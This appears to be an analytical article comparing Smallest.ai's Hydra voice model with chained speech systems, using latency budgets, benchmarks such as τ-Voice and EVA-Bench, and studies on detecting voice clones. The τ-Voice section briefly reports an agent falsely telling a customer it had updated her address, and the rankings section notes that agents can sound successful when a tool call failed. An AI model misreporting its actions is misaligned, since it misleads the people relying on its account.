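Twilio's guide sets launch latency targets for each part of a chain. The targets are medians, so half of all replies may take longer, and Twilio describes them as a starting point for a simple system rather than the best achievable.

| Part of the delay | Target (ms) | Upper limit (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speech-to-text, including turn detection | 350 | 500 |
| Language model, to its first token | 375 | 750 |
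| Text-to-speech, to its first audio | 100 | 250 |
| Sum of the three parts | 825 | 1,500 |
| Twilio's figure for the whole platform | 885 | 1,100 |
| Twilio's figure from the caller's mouth to her ear | 1,115 | 1,400 |

The targets for the three models add up to 825 of the platform's 885 milliseconds, which leaves 60 for moving data between them. The phone network and its equipment account for another 230. The models' upper limits, however, add up to 1,500 milliseconds, which is more than Twilio allows for the platform or even the whole trip. A team could therefore keep every model within its limit and still build an agent that is too slow. The language model alone can cause this. If it takes 750 milliseconds while the other two models meet their targets, the total is already 1,200.

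Smallest.ai's chain looks reasonable against these numbers, though less impressive than its older marketing suggests. Electron V2 averaged 53 milliseconds to the first token, while the current model card lists only "under 300", which is still within Twilio's target. Lightning's 200 milliseconds is over Twilio's target for speech but within its limit. With Pulse at about 300 under heavy load, the three figures add up to as much as 800 milliseconds. Pulse's best figure of under 100 and Electron V2's average would reduce the total to about 350.

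Even the higher total may understate the delay. Pulse's 300 milliseconds is the time to its first piece of text, which can arrive while the caller is still talking. The final text arrives about one second after the end of an utterance on an ordinary connection, according to the model card. An agent that waited for it would use up Twilio's whole platform target before the language model started.

The budget also leaves out tool calls. To answer the woman with the jacket, the language model has to run once to request her order details and again to write the reply, so she waits through two language model delays plus the database lookup. Electron can write a filler phrase along with the tool call, so that Lightning says something like "let me check that" during the lookup. The caller then hears a voice sooner, although the filler doesn't speed up her answer.

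Twilio's internal benchmarks show a median latency of 491 milliseconds for ConversationRelay, its managed service for running chained systems. The service handles the audio and leaves the language model to the customer, so the figure probably excludes the language model, the largest source of delay. Subtracting the language model's share from Twilio's platform latency target leaves 510 milliseconds, almost the same as the reported median.

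### How a chain saves time

Streaming reduces delay the most because each part starts on the unfinished output of the one before. Speech-to-text sends words as it recognizes them, and text-to-speech begins before the language model has finished its answer. Twilio therefore counts only the time to the language model's first token and tells builders to rule out any model that cannot stream. That count slightly understates the delay, because text-to-speech needs more than one word to sound natural. Lightning has a mode that collects fragments of text and joins them at sentence boundaries before speaking them, so the voice should start sooner when the first sentence is short.

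Better turn detection can also save time. Twilio puts the usual default at about 500 milliseconds of silence, which uses up the whole upper limit for speech-to-text. A trained detector can speed up the typical reply by responding sooner to a finished sentence. But the slowest replies get slower, because if a bad line or an unfamiliar accent makes a finished request look incomplete, the agent stays silent until a backup timer runs out.

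A system can also start responding early and cancel the response if the caller resumes speaking. The language model and speech synthesis need several hundred milliseconds to produce any sound, so the software can cancel a reply within that time before the caller hears it. Cancelling is difficult because it involves several steps. Twilio lists clearing the waiting audio, stopping the language model, cancelling any open tool requests and correcting the conversation history. If these steps are not synchronized, the caller hears a stutter.

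LiveKit's *Turn Detection for Voice Agents* points out that a speech-to-speech model that manages its own turns has fewer parts to go wrong but gives developers less direct control over its timing. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, has also trained a model to decide when the agent should stop talking. Most agents use a voice detector that cannot tell "mm-hm", a cough or a nearby television from a real attempt to interrupt.

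LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* describes a model that uses the first few hundred milliseconds of such a sound to classify it by its onset, length, pitch and rhythm. LiveKit trained it on hundreds of hours of human conversation with added noise, because conversations with machines contain too few good examples.

LiveKit reports that the model catches 100% of real interruptions once the two voices have overlapped for half a second, and that 86% of the sounds it treats as interruptions are real ones. It rejects 51% of the sounds that would have stopped an agent with an ordinary voice detector. If all three figures come from the same recordings, about 42 of every 100 sounds that set off the ordinary detector were real interruptions and 58 were false alarms, and the new model rejected 51 of those false alarms. The agent needs a median of 216 milliseconds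 of audio before it stops for an interruption. LiveKit does not give the number of recordings, and a perfect score on a small set would be weak evidence.

Even with that doubt, the model lets an agent in a chained system keep talking when a caller says "mm-hm", which Hydra's developer documentation does not show Hydra doing. The model does not help the agent make such acknowledgements itself.

### Starting the work before the caller finishes

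A chain can also try the early lookup shown in Smallest.ai's parcel diagram. *Building Interactive Real-Time Agents with Asynchronous I/O and Speculative Tool Calling* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, May 2026), from a group based at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a way to do this with text. Software passes the request to a language model a few words at a time. After each piece, the model reasons briefly and then calls a tool, pauses or, if the request is complete, answers. New words or a tool's result can interrupt its reasoning.

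An agent that uses tools before the caller finishes speaking risks acting on half a sentence. To limit that risk, Hooper and colleagues sorted the tools by hand into those that only read information and those that change something. A lookup can run at once because the software can discard the result. The software delays any action with lasting effects until the caller has finished and the model has stopped revising its plan. In the jacket call, the agent could fetch order 44719 as soon as it had the last digit, but it would not create a return label yet. If the caller then said she meant a different order, the model could replace or cancel the lookup. The group took the idea from computer processors, which hold back changes to memory until it is certain that an instruction should run.

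They tested the method on OpenAI's Realtime API without retraining the model, using 500 tasks from each of two existing datasets. HotpotQA contains questions that need several searches, and TinyAgent contains tasks for a personal assistant on a laptop. They then collected a harder set of spoken requests from 24 people, with the usual hesitations and changes of mind, and kept 177 after cleaning. They reported results on this set only for two small models, which they had trained to work with partial requests.

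| Test | Model | Seconds, standard → early start | Accuracy, standard → early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | OpenAI Realtime API | 4.5 → 3.6 | 71.6% → 71.0% |
| TinyAgent | OpenAI Realtime API | 7.6 → 4.4 | 54.9% → 53.2% |
| Spontaneous requests | Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3 → 14.3 | 22.0% → 13.6% |
| Spontaneous requests | Llama-3.2-3B | 5.6 → 9.3 | 19.2% → 15.3% |

On the first two sets, an early start made the OpenAI service 1.3 and 1.7 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy, but the faster times were still several seconds long. In these tests, a program sent the service text rather than audio, on a schedule taken from synthetic speech, and the TinyAgent tools had simulated delays of half a second to a second. A very good speech-to-text model might supply similar input, so the result is more relevant to chained systems than the choice of a speech-to-speech service suggests.

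The small models sped up even more on the standard sets, to 1.6 to 2.2 times their normal speed, but only after special training. With ordinary training, Qwen's accuracy on TinyAgent fell from 65.6% to 14.3% when requests arrived in pieces. Electron is about the same size, so it would probably need similar training to work this way.

The method failed on spontaneous requests. Both small models became slower and less accurate and tended to repeat actions. The timings come from ten requests per model, so the exact slowdown is uncertain, but the drop in accuracy was clear for Qwen. This failure matters because the method has to handle callers who correct themselves mid-sentence. The paper shows that an agent doesn't need a single, unified audio model to look things up during a request. It doesn't show that a chain can do this reliably on a real support line, and Smallest.ai has published no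 comparable test of Hydra.

### GPT-Live's division between talking and thinking

OpenAI's GPT-Live uses one voice model for both ends of the chain, listening and speaking, and a separate text-based model for the harder work in the middle. Twilio was already describing a similar design in 2025, with a light conversational model in front and slower reasoning in the background. OpenAI changed the front model, which is now full-duplex and has no separate turn detector deciding when it may reply.

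The voice model decides whether to answer a question itself or delegate it. If the caller asks when the shop closes and the hours are in its instructions, it can tell her. If she wants to return a jacket, it hands the request to the backend model, which looks up the order, applies the rules and makes any changes. The voice model can keep talking to her in the meantime. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that audio travels on its own path, so a slow database delays the answer that depends on it but cannot interrupt the sound.

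OpenAI saves time on the hand-off by preparing the backend model at the start of the call. The server loads the opening context before anyone asks a question and keeps the same session ready for later requests. Uberti and Malkani admit that the voice model still "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response".

Developers got access to GPT-Live-1 on September 10, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), they can choose the backend model, including one from another company. They can use a cheap model for order updates and a stronger one for complicated complaints. This restores one of the main attractions of a chained system. But buyers cannot replace the voice model this way, so they depend on OpenAI for everything the caller hears.

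GPT-Live also supplies transcripts, but they play a different role from those in a chain. In ChatGPT, a server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out whose turn it is, and divides overlapping speech into messages. It keeps a provisional version for the screen and a final one for the record, and usually leaves out an "mm-hm". For an auditor, GPT-Live falls somewhere between a chain and Hydra. The shop can log what its backend received and which tools the backend called, but it is much harder to tell from the record why the voice model delegated a request or answered it alone.

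Much like Smallest.ai, OpenAI now argues that every hand-off in a chain adds delay and can lose timing or context. Its design almost completely resolves Smallest.ai's objection about turn-taking, because the voice model processes the caller's audio while it speaks and while the backend works. It partly resolves the objection about delay, since a greeting or a simple answer no longer has to pass through three models, but a refund decision still has to wait for the backend.

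Two-part systems also partly answer the objection about tone. The voice model can detect anger in a caller's "fine" and soften its own reply. The backend works from text, so its decision about whether to offer her a refund can take her anger into account only if the text conveys it.

Kamath's complaint about separate parts that developers must fit together still partly applies. OpenAI quotes one customer who removed 23,000 lines of code by replacing a chain with GPT-Live, but the voice model and the backend are still separate. In its developer testing guide, OpenAI recommends checking separately that the voice model delegated the right task, that the backend carried it out and that the caller heard the true result. In one test, a caller asks for a table on "August 7—sorry, August 6". To pass, the agent must make exactly one reservation, for August 6, and confirm it only after the booking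 has gone through.

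## Whether one model replies faster and completes more tasks

Smallest.ai's main evidence that Hydra is quick and reliable comes from AIEWF, a public test named after the AI Engineer World's Fair, a developer conference. Daily, which makes tools for building voice agents, released the test in early 2026 and explains it in *Benchmarking LLMs for Voice Agent Use Cases*. The model acts as an agent and is given written instructions, about 12,000 tokens of background facts and half a dozen tools for jobs such as recording a dietary request. Software plays the model 30 recorded user turns in a fixed order, regardless of how it answers, and repeats the conversation ten times.

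A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judges every reply. A turn passes only if the model being tested called the right tool with the right details, followed its instructions and stated the facts correctly. The judging is fairly strict. For example, a model fails a turn if it asks for a name the user has already given. For speech models, Daily also records both sides of the conversation and measures voice-to-voice latency from the recording. It reports turns with tool calls separately because they take longer.

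Smallest AI publishes these results for Hydra and eight rivals:

| Model | Turns passed | Median delay, no tool (ms) | Longest delay, no tool (ms) | Mean delay, with tool (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ultravox v0.7 | 97.7% | 864 | 1,888 | 2,406 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (low) | 96.0% | 1,728 | 4,032 | 2,005 |
| Hydra | 95.9% | 864 | 1,984 | 1,624 |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 95.3% | 2,336 | 4,800 | 2,753 |
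| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 93.3% | 1,152 | 2,304 | 2,251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview | 91.7% | 1,632 | 5,664 | 3,172 |
| GPT-Realtime | 86.7% | 1,536 | 4,672 | 2,199 |
| Gemini Live | 86.0% | 2,624 | 30,000 | 4,082 |
| Nova 2 Sonic | not given | 1,280 | 3,232 | 1,689 |

Hydra ranks third in turns passed, ties for the shortest median delay and has the shortest delay on tool turns. No other model in the table does well on all three measures. Hydra's typical reply still takes much longer than Entrepreneur India's threshold of 200 to 300 milliseconds.

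### How far to trust the table

Smallest.ai describes the test as head-to-head, with every model under the same conditions. But its figures for five of the eight rivals match, to the millisecond, those Kwindla Kramer of Daily published in *Multi-Turn Eval*, the page that holds the test's code and scores. Daily warns that no two runs give the same results, so Smallest.ai almost certainly copied these figures. Reusing public results is normal, but it means Hydra and those five models ran at different times and perhaps from different places on the network. Hydra's 65-millisecond lead over Nova 2 Sonic on tool turns is too small to mean much under those conditions.

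On tool turns, kwindla also lists an older xAI model, Grok Realtime, at 1,472 milliseconds, which is faster than Hydra. Smallest.ai's table has a newer xAI model instead. Leaving out the older one was reasonable because its sessions often broke down beyond recovery, but Hydra is the fastest only among the nine models in the company's table.

The company's definition of delay raises another doubt, although its figures suggest that it used Daily's method instead. Smallest AI's *Metrics Overview* measures delay from the moment Hydra's server reports that speech has stopped. If the server waited half a second before deciding the caller had finished, that half second would be left out, whereas Daily's method, which works from the recording, would include it. Daily's speech detector works in steps of about 30 milliseconds, and nearly every median and maximum in the table, including both of Hydra's,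 is an exact multiple of 32. Timestamps from a server would be unlikely to fall on those steps.

The 95.9% pass rate is also inconsistent with the 300 turns Smallest AI says it covers, because 287 passes would be 95.7% and 288 would be 96.0%. The other seven published rates are all possible with 300 turns. The company timed 288 turns (224 without a tool and 64 with one), but 95.9% isn't possible with that total either. It is possible with any total from 290 to 296, in each case with exactly twelve failures.

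So between four and ten turns probably went unscored. If the judge had counted them all as failures, Hydra's rate would fall to between 92.7% and 94.7%, below Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 and possibly below GPT-Realtime-1.5. There may be an innocent explanation, since kwindla also scores a few text models on incomplete sets. Averaging ten separate percentages could also produce the same figure. The company doesn't say whether it tested version 1.0 or 1.1.

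### From one turn to a whole call

A caller needs the whole conversation to go well, and a high pass rate on single turns does not guarantee that. If every turn had the same chance *p* of passing, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless 30-turn call would be *p*³⁰. That gives about 28% for Hydra, which has a pass rate of 95.9%, and 50% for Ultravox.

Failures tend to cluster, because some turns are harder than others and an early mistake can cause later ones. Twelve failures in ten calls could all have happened in one call, or every call could have had at least one. Ultravox's seven failures mean that between three and nine of its calls were flawless. Smallest.ai could show how many calls were flawless by publishing the results for each call. The two models differ by about five turns in 300, which could easily be due to chance.

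Many failures would also do little harm. A caller might hardly notice an unnecessary question, though a wrong order number is another matter.

### Ultravox listens directly but borrows its voice

Ultravox is the most informative rival to compare with Hydra because the two tie on ordinary turns. Its company also calls it a speech-to-speech model. In *Why speech-to-speech is the future for AI voice agents*, founder Zach Koch (2026) bases that label on how the model processes speech input, which is to reason directly on the audio without transcribing it first.

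According to its model card, Ultravox takes in speech or text but generates only text. Its engineers trained the parts that convert sound into a form a language model can use, and attached them to an existing language model, GLM 4.6, which they left unchanged. The company's hosted service then adds a voice, and Ultravox (2025) lists two text-to-speech suppliers, ElevenLabs and Cartesia. Ultravox is therefore a hybrid, with one model that processes speech and generates a text reply and another that converts the reply to speech.

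This result weakens Smallest.ai's case for a single model. Ultravox passes its reply along as text, yet its median delay is the same as Hydra's and its longest delay is slightly shorter. Ultravox is also large, since the GLM 4.6 model it uses has 355 billion parameters. The result does support the narrower idea that a voice agent can work without a transcript of the caller.

Hydra's lead of 782 milliseconds on tool turns is large enough to take seriously, even though the test conditions differed. Smallest AI gives three reasons: Hydra starts sending the details of a tool call before it has finished writing them, its turn detection adapts to the speaker's pace, and it never converts speech to text and back. The last two should help on every turn, but Hydra has no lead over Ultravox on turns without tools, so the early start on tool calls is the most likely of the three. A language model in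 a chain could do the same. Ultravox may also lose time because its much larger model has to run again after the tool returns.

### Text models on the same conversation

Daily gave the same 30 turns to ordinary language models as text. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, passed all 300 turns. To estimate the delay in a well-built chain, kwindla suggests adding 500 milliseconds to the time a model takes to produce its first token:

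| Text model | Turns passed | Median to first token (ms) | Slowest 5% take at least (ms) | Estimated median delay in a chain (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 850 | 4,126 | 1,350 |
| GLM-5 | 99.7% | 840 | 865 | 1,340 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.0% | 637 | 1,615 | 1,137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.3% | 536 | 1,771 | 1,036 |
| gpt-oss-120b on Groq | 86.3% | 98 | 217 | 598 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes almost as long to produce its first word of text as Hydra takes to start speaking. One in twenty of Claude's replies takes more than four seconds, which callers would find hard to accept. GLM-5 is a better candidate because it failed only one turn and its timing hardly varies. A chain built around GLM-5 would reply about half a second later than Hydra.

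GLM-5 would reply within the 1,500 milliseconds that Daily wants. But Daily also says a model is too slow for most voice agents if it needs much more than 700 milliseconds to produce its first token, as GLM-5 does. Claude Haiku 4.5 meets both limits and passes more turns than Hydra.

The figures for these chains are estimates, and the text models had an easier task because they received the user's words without transcription errors. The comparison mainly shows that Hydra is roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds faster than an accurate chain would be and has no clear advantage in accuracy.

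### Support calls with a simulated customer

The fixed AIEWF script cannot show whether an agent recovers from a misunderstanding, because the next recorded turn plays whatever the agent says. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated customer who responds to what the agent does. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a customer-service AI company and a different firm from the investor Sierra Ventures.

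The test has 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 50 in airlines and 114 in telecom. The agent must follow the business's rules and use its tools, and it passes if it leaves the database in the right state and tells the customer what they need to know. The software exchanges sound in 200-millisecond slices, so both sides can talk at once. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the simulated customer should interrupt or say "mm-hm". In the realistic version, customers have varied accents and sometimes cough or speak to someone else in the room, dogs bark, and the line drops fragments of sound.

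Ray and colleagues tested speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which completed 31% to 51% of tasks on a clean line and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. GPT-5 completed 85%, but it worked in text and had time to reason, so the gap doesn't show how speech-to-speech models compare with chains of models. The older GPT-4.1, which answers without lengthy reasoning, completed 54% in text, only slightly more than the best speech model on a clean line.

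Some failures resembled the risks in the jacket call. Agents often could not proceed because they got a customer's name or email address wrong, even when she spelled it out. One told a customer that it had updated her shipping address when it had made no tool call. OpenAI's model correctly ignored only 6% of backchannels, coughs and remarks meant for someone else.

Smallest AI reports an average score of 35.6 for Hydra on this test, second among five models. The leader scored 38.3, GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 35.3, and the other two scored 30.4 and 25.8. The scores for the xAI, OpenAI and Google models match those Ray and colleagues found under realistic conditions, so Hydra was presumably tested under those conditions too. They also match a simple average across the three industries, so a single airline task changes the total by about 0.7 points, more than twice Hydra's 0.3-point lead over GPT-Realtime-1.5.

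Smallest AI ranks Hydra third in telecom, fifth in airline and tenth in retail. The company's table shows only four rivals, so it omits at least five models that beat Hydra in retail. Retail tasks depend heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers, and Hydra's stated weaknesses include rare names and mixed codes.

Smallest.ai's τ-Voice table also omits newer rivals that would rank above Hydra. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, reported τ-Voice scores of 52.1% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 and 39.8% for GPT-Realtime-2 on its high setting. Smallest.ai does include both model families in its AIEWF table, where they are much slower than Hydra.

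Simulated calls are difficult to pass in other tests too. *DuplexWorld* (2026) tested voice agents in six simulated settings, and no system completed more than 67.4% of tasks in any of them.

### Following a speaker who changes her mind

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) uses 452 conversations recorded from 47 people, with the hesitations and corrections that a script usually omits. The model receives the conversation so far and has to answer only the last turn. It may need to remember an earlier detail, keep to an instruction, stay consistent with what it said before, or follow a correction such as "four yuccas, hmm no six". In some conversations the clue is a sound, such as heavy rain in the background before the speaker asks what to wear.

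Human writers broke the ideal answers into 1,712 separate requirements, and a model's answer passes only if it meets every requirement set for it. Scores are low partly by design, because contributors kept each conversation going until an existing model failed. The best score in the original study was 54.65%, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which replied in text after time to reason.

Smallest AI reports that Hydra passed 147 of the 452 conversations, or 32.52%. GPT-Realtime-2 passed 37.61% and GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 34.73%, ten conversations more than Hydra, while Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni scored lower. Hydra is therefore in the same group as established speech models from much larger companies, which is creditable for a company of about 60 people. But it still failed about two out of three conversations in which someone spoke naturally and changed their mind or relied on something they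 had said earlier. Judges read the text of the answers, so the test doesn't measure speed or the sound of the voice.

### Accuracy against the caller's experience

Smallest.ai produced all of these Hydra scores itself, and none of the three tests runs complete chains and speech-to-speech models through the same live calls. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) does, but it doesn't test Hydra. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which coverage of the seed round had named as a Smallest.ai customer.

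Researchers compared seven chains, two hybrids and three speech-to-speech models on 213 tasks for airline customers, hospital staff and office workers with computer problems. A simulated caller attempted each task five times, and software checked every call for the caller's mistakes before scoring the agent. A call passed on accuracy if the agent made exactly the right changes, kept to the facts and rules, and spoke important details such as confirmation codes correctly. It passed on experience if the agent replied at the right times, moved the conversation forward and kept its answers short.

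| System | Design | Passed on accuracy | Passed on experience |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 | Chain | 50.4% | 0.7% |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash and Conversational v3 | Chain | 49.0% | 2.4% |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B and Voxtral | Chain | 20.5% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Hybrid | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Ultravox | Hybrid | 27.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 46.7% | 57% |

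The best chains were about as accurate as the best speech-to-speech model but almost never met the standard for experience, nearly always because of timing. Passing required a turn-taking score of at least 0.8 out of 1. Speech-to-speech models averaged 0.82 to 0.83, while chains averaged 0.28 to 0.58. The three most accurate chains took more than five seconds on average to reply after a tool call. The fastest chains used weaker language models and made more mistakes.

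This is the best independent evidence for Smallest.ai's argument about delay, but the test put chains at a disadvantage. Bogavelli and colleagues used each product's default turn detection and left out common time-saving techniques, including speaking before a tool call and starting to turn the language model's reply into speech before it is complete. Twilio's guide treats that last technique as essential. The simulated caller also rarely interrupted, so the test provides little evidence about barge-in.

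When the caller spoke with a French accent, chains completed about 10 percentage points fewer tasks, while no speech-to-speech model became significantly less accurate. With café noise added, chains lost 19 points and speech-to-speech models less than 5. Transcription accuracy seems to explain much of the difference, since the chains that transcribed names and codes best also completed the most tasks. However, the test used only one French-accented voice, and in the τ-Voice study, accents lowered the retail score of xAI's speech model by 18 points and that of Google's by only 1.

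No design completed tasks reliably. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had an estimated 28% chance of getting a task right five times in a row, compared with 22% for the most accurate chain.

EVA-Bench also casts doubt on how well AIEWF scores predict performance on real calls. Ultravox beat GPT-Realtime-1.5 on the fixed AIEWF script by 97.7% to 93.3%. But with a simulated caller who reacted to the model's answers, Ultravox passed on accuracy in only 27.0% of calls, compared with 46.7% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. Hydra's 95.9% on AIEWF may be just as poor a guide to how it would perform on real calls.

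### The independent rankings

Hydra does not appear in either of the two most closely followed rankings of voice agents, the Speech to Speech Index and the Speech Agent Arena, both published by Artificial Analysis.

When the index began in June 2026, it gave equal weight to spoken reasoning puzzles, conversational timing and τ-Voice, and GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2. According to Artificial Analysis' Chinese-language leaderboard, the current index is a weighted average of reasoning, τ-Voice and two results from the arena, so early and recent scores are not directly comparable.

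According to *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants in the arena have separate live conversations with two unnamed systems on the same task, such as ordering takeout, and choose the one they prefer. Their votes determine each system's Elo rating, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. In conversations that require a tool, Artificial Analysis also records whether the system took the right action.

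The table lists the top five models on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in early December 2026. It also includes two older models to show how quickly the field has moved.

| Model | Index | τ-Voice 2.0 | Live tasks completed | Preference (Elo) | Seconds to first sound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 90.1 | 82.8% | 93.0% | 1,051 | 0.80 |
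| Phonic 1 (High) | 88.9 | 79.9% | 93.8% | 1,014 | 0.61 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 1,062 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 84.7 | 75.0% | 90.8% | 949 | 0.39 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.3 | 74.5% | 88.3% | 984 | 1.34 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 68.8 | 38.8% | 87.9% | 1,000 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 62.8 | 26.2% | 74.1% | 1,078 | 0.96 |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 is a rough guide to where Hydra might stand, because the two score within about two points of each other on both τ-Voice and Audio MultiChallenge in Smallest.ai's own tables. GPT-Realtime-1.5 is more than 20 points behind the leader. The leading models now complete about twice as many τ-Voice tasks as Hydra did. Artificial Analysis now uses version 2.0 of τ-Voice, but GPT-Realtime-2 on its high setting scored 39.8% in both June and December, which suggests that the new version is not much easier.

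People in the arena don't always prefer the most capable system. Phonic 1, from a voice AI startup, led the index in October 2026 but came eighth in live preference. By December it was sixth among the speech models on the leaderboard, and its successor was fifth. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting ranks first in preference but fails about a quarter of its tasks. Artificial Analysis notes that an agent can sound as if it has done what the caller asked even when the tool call went wrong. A caller may therefore be satisfied with the call and learn only later that, for example, no return label is coming.

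On the usual Elo scale, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's 27-point lead over Phonic 1.1 means that people would choose the Gemini model about 54% of the time, so the gap is smaller than it may look. Grok Voice 3.0 has the highest task success on the list and is almost level with the leaders in preference, which shows that an agent can be both pleasant and competent.

Artificial Analysis found in August that people generally preferred faster systems, but there are exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its high setting has a preference rating of 1,063, well above Gemini 4 Live's, even though it takes 2.99 seconds to produce its first sound on the reasoning puzzles and Gemini 4 Live takes 0.39 seconds.

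### Comparing designs with the same language model

A ranking of finished products reflects both the products' design and the quality of the models inside them. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives one sign of how much quality matters. In its September standings, a standard chain from ElevenLabs completed 90.5% of tasks, third among 21 systems, and came fifth in preference. Chains from Deepgram and Inworld completed 73.7% and 69.9%. Speech-to-speech models ranged from 29.1% to 94.7%. Completion rates differed much more within each design than between the two designs' best systems.

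Gosai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of design by giving the same language models the Audio MultiChallenge conversations both as recordings and as transcripts made by Whisper, a speech-to-text model. They reported results for the 67 conversations with sound clues or interruptions separately from those for the other 385.

| Language model | Other conversations: heard | Other conversations: read | Sound clues or interruptions: heard | Sound clues or interruptions: read |
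|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.6% | 49.9% | 49.3% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Thinking) | 41.6% | 45.7% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 51.2% | not tested | 35.8% |

Hearing the audio directly helped the two stronger Gemini models, especially when the sound carried information that the words did not, which supports Smallest.ai's argument about tone. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better with the sound clues and slightly worse on the rest. A strong language model could also make up for not hearing the audio. GPT-5, reading transcripts, passed about 49% of all 452 conversations, well above Hydra's 32.5%, though the study did not measure how long GPT-5 took.

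All these models answered in text, so the comparison covers only the listening half of a speech-to-speech design. Gosai and colleagues also compared models that could answer in either text or speech. Their average pass rate fell from 19.4% in text to 16.8% in speech. The drop is small, but it favors using a separate model to produce the speech, as Ultravox does.

EVA-Bench includes a similar comparison. Gemini 3 Flash passed on accuracy in 49.0% of calls when it read transcripts and 43.1% when it listened directly and passed text to a separate voice model. This suggests that direct listening does not automatically lead to more completed tasks, but it does not prove that transcripts are better, because the margins of error overlap and the two systems ran on different software.

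The evidence that a single model replies faster and picks up more than the speaker's words is therefore stronger than the evidence that it completes more tasks. Even on speed, the Ultravox result suggests that using a separate voice model doesn't cause the delay. Nobody has published a comparison of Hydra with a chain built on the same language model. As a useful substitute, Smallest.ai could run a chain of its own models, Pulse, Electron and Lightning, through the same AIEWF conversation.

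## Whether listeners can tell the machine from a person

Smallest AI advertises Hydra as a model that "remembers, reasons, and responds like a human." The benchmarks it publishes for Hydra mainly measure delay, correct turns and completed tasks, rather than how human it seems. The woman with the jacket could get a quick, correct refund from an agent even if she recognized it as a machine from its first word.

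"Indistinguishable from a human" can mean that a recorded sentence sounds as if a person spoke it, that a synthetic voice sounds like a particular person, or that a live conversation with the system seems like one with a person. A system can succeed at one and fail at another, so each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result if people cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded sentence sounds human | Mix human and synthetic clips and ask whether each is human | Listeners answer "human" equally often for both kinds |
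| A voice matches a particular person | Play two clips and ask whether one person spoke both | Listeners answer "same" as often for a person and her clone as for two real clips of her, and rarely for two different people |
| A live conversation passes for human | Connect callers at random to a person or a machine and ask which it was | Callers answer "human" equally often for both |

If half the clips are human, a listener who guesses will get 50% right. But 50% is a poor pass mark for the synthetic clips alone, because listeners may also mistake real recordings for synthetic ones. For example, listeners who call 40% of synthetic clips human hear a large difference if they call 80% of real recordings human, but almost none if they call only 42% of real recordings human.

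Psychologists use a measure called *d′* ("d prime") to separate the ability to hear a difference from a habit of giving one answer:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of human clips that listeners call human, *F* is the share of synthetic clips they call human, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A *d′* of zero means listeners cannot tell the two apart. The examples above give *d′* values of about 1.1 and 0.05.

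### Recordings of a single voice

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared 40 real speakers with two kinds of synthetic voice from ElevenLabs. These were clones of the same speakers, each made from about four minutes of recordings, and generic voices, for which the researchers chose only a gender, an age group and an accent. In each experiment, 50 listeners in the UK heard every voice read one sentence and judged whether it was human.

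One group of listeners called 41% of the generic voices human and 81% of the real ones. A second group called 58% of the clones human and 62% of the real voices. Both groups heard the same real recordings, so the other voices played alongside them changed how human they sounded. Lavan and colleagues then played all three kinds to a third group, which called 39% of the generic voices, 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human.

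Listeners heard almost no difference between cloned voices and human ones, but the test materials made that result easier to achieve. The researchers removed breaths and background noise from every clip and chose human recordings without reading mistakes. They also generated a new synthetic clip whenever they heard a glitch, which a phone agent can't do during a live call.

The first two groups had also rated how trustworthy each voice sounded, before they learned that some were synthetic. Generic voices averaged 57.9 out of 100 and the real people in the same experiment averaged 53.8, although these listeners later identified most of the generic voices as AI. Callers may therefore trust the voice of a shop's agent even if it doesn't pass for human.

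In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used less polished speech. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans who had recorded themselves through a web application, at home or elsewhere, both reading sentences and answering open questions. The clips averaged about five seconds. The 300 listeners correctly identified about 67% of the real clips but mistook about 39% of the clones for real voices. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech.

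Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that any voice was synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, 100% of the pairs of real clips from one person, and 11% of the pairs from two people with similar voices. The clones were therefore more convincing as copies of a particular speaker than as human speech. Suspicion may explain part of the difference, since only the listeners judging whether a voice was real knew that some clips were fake.

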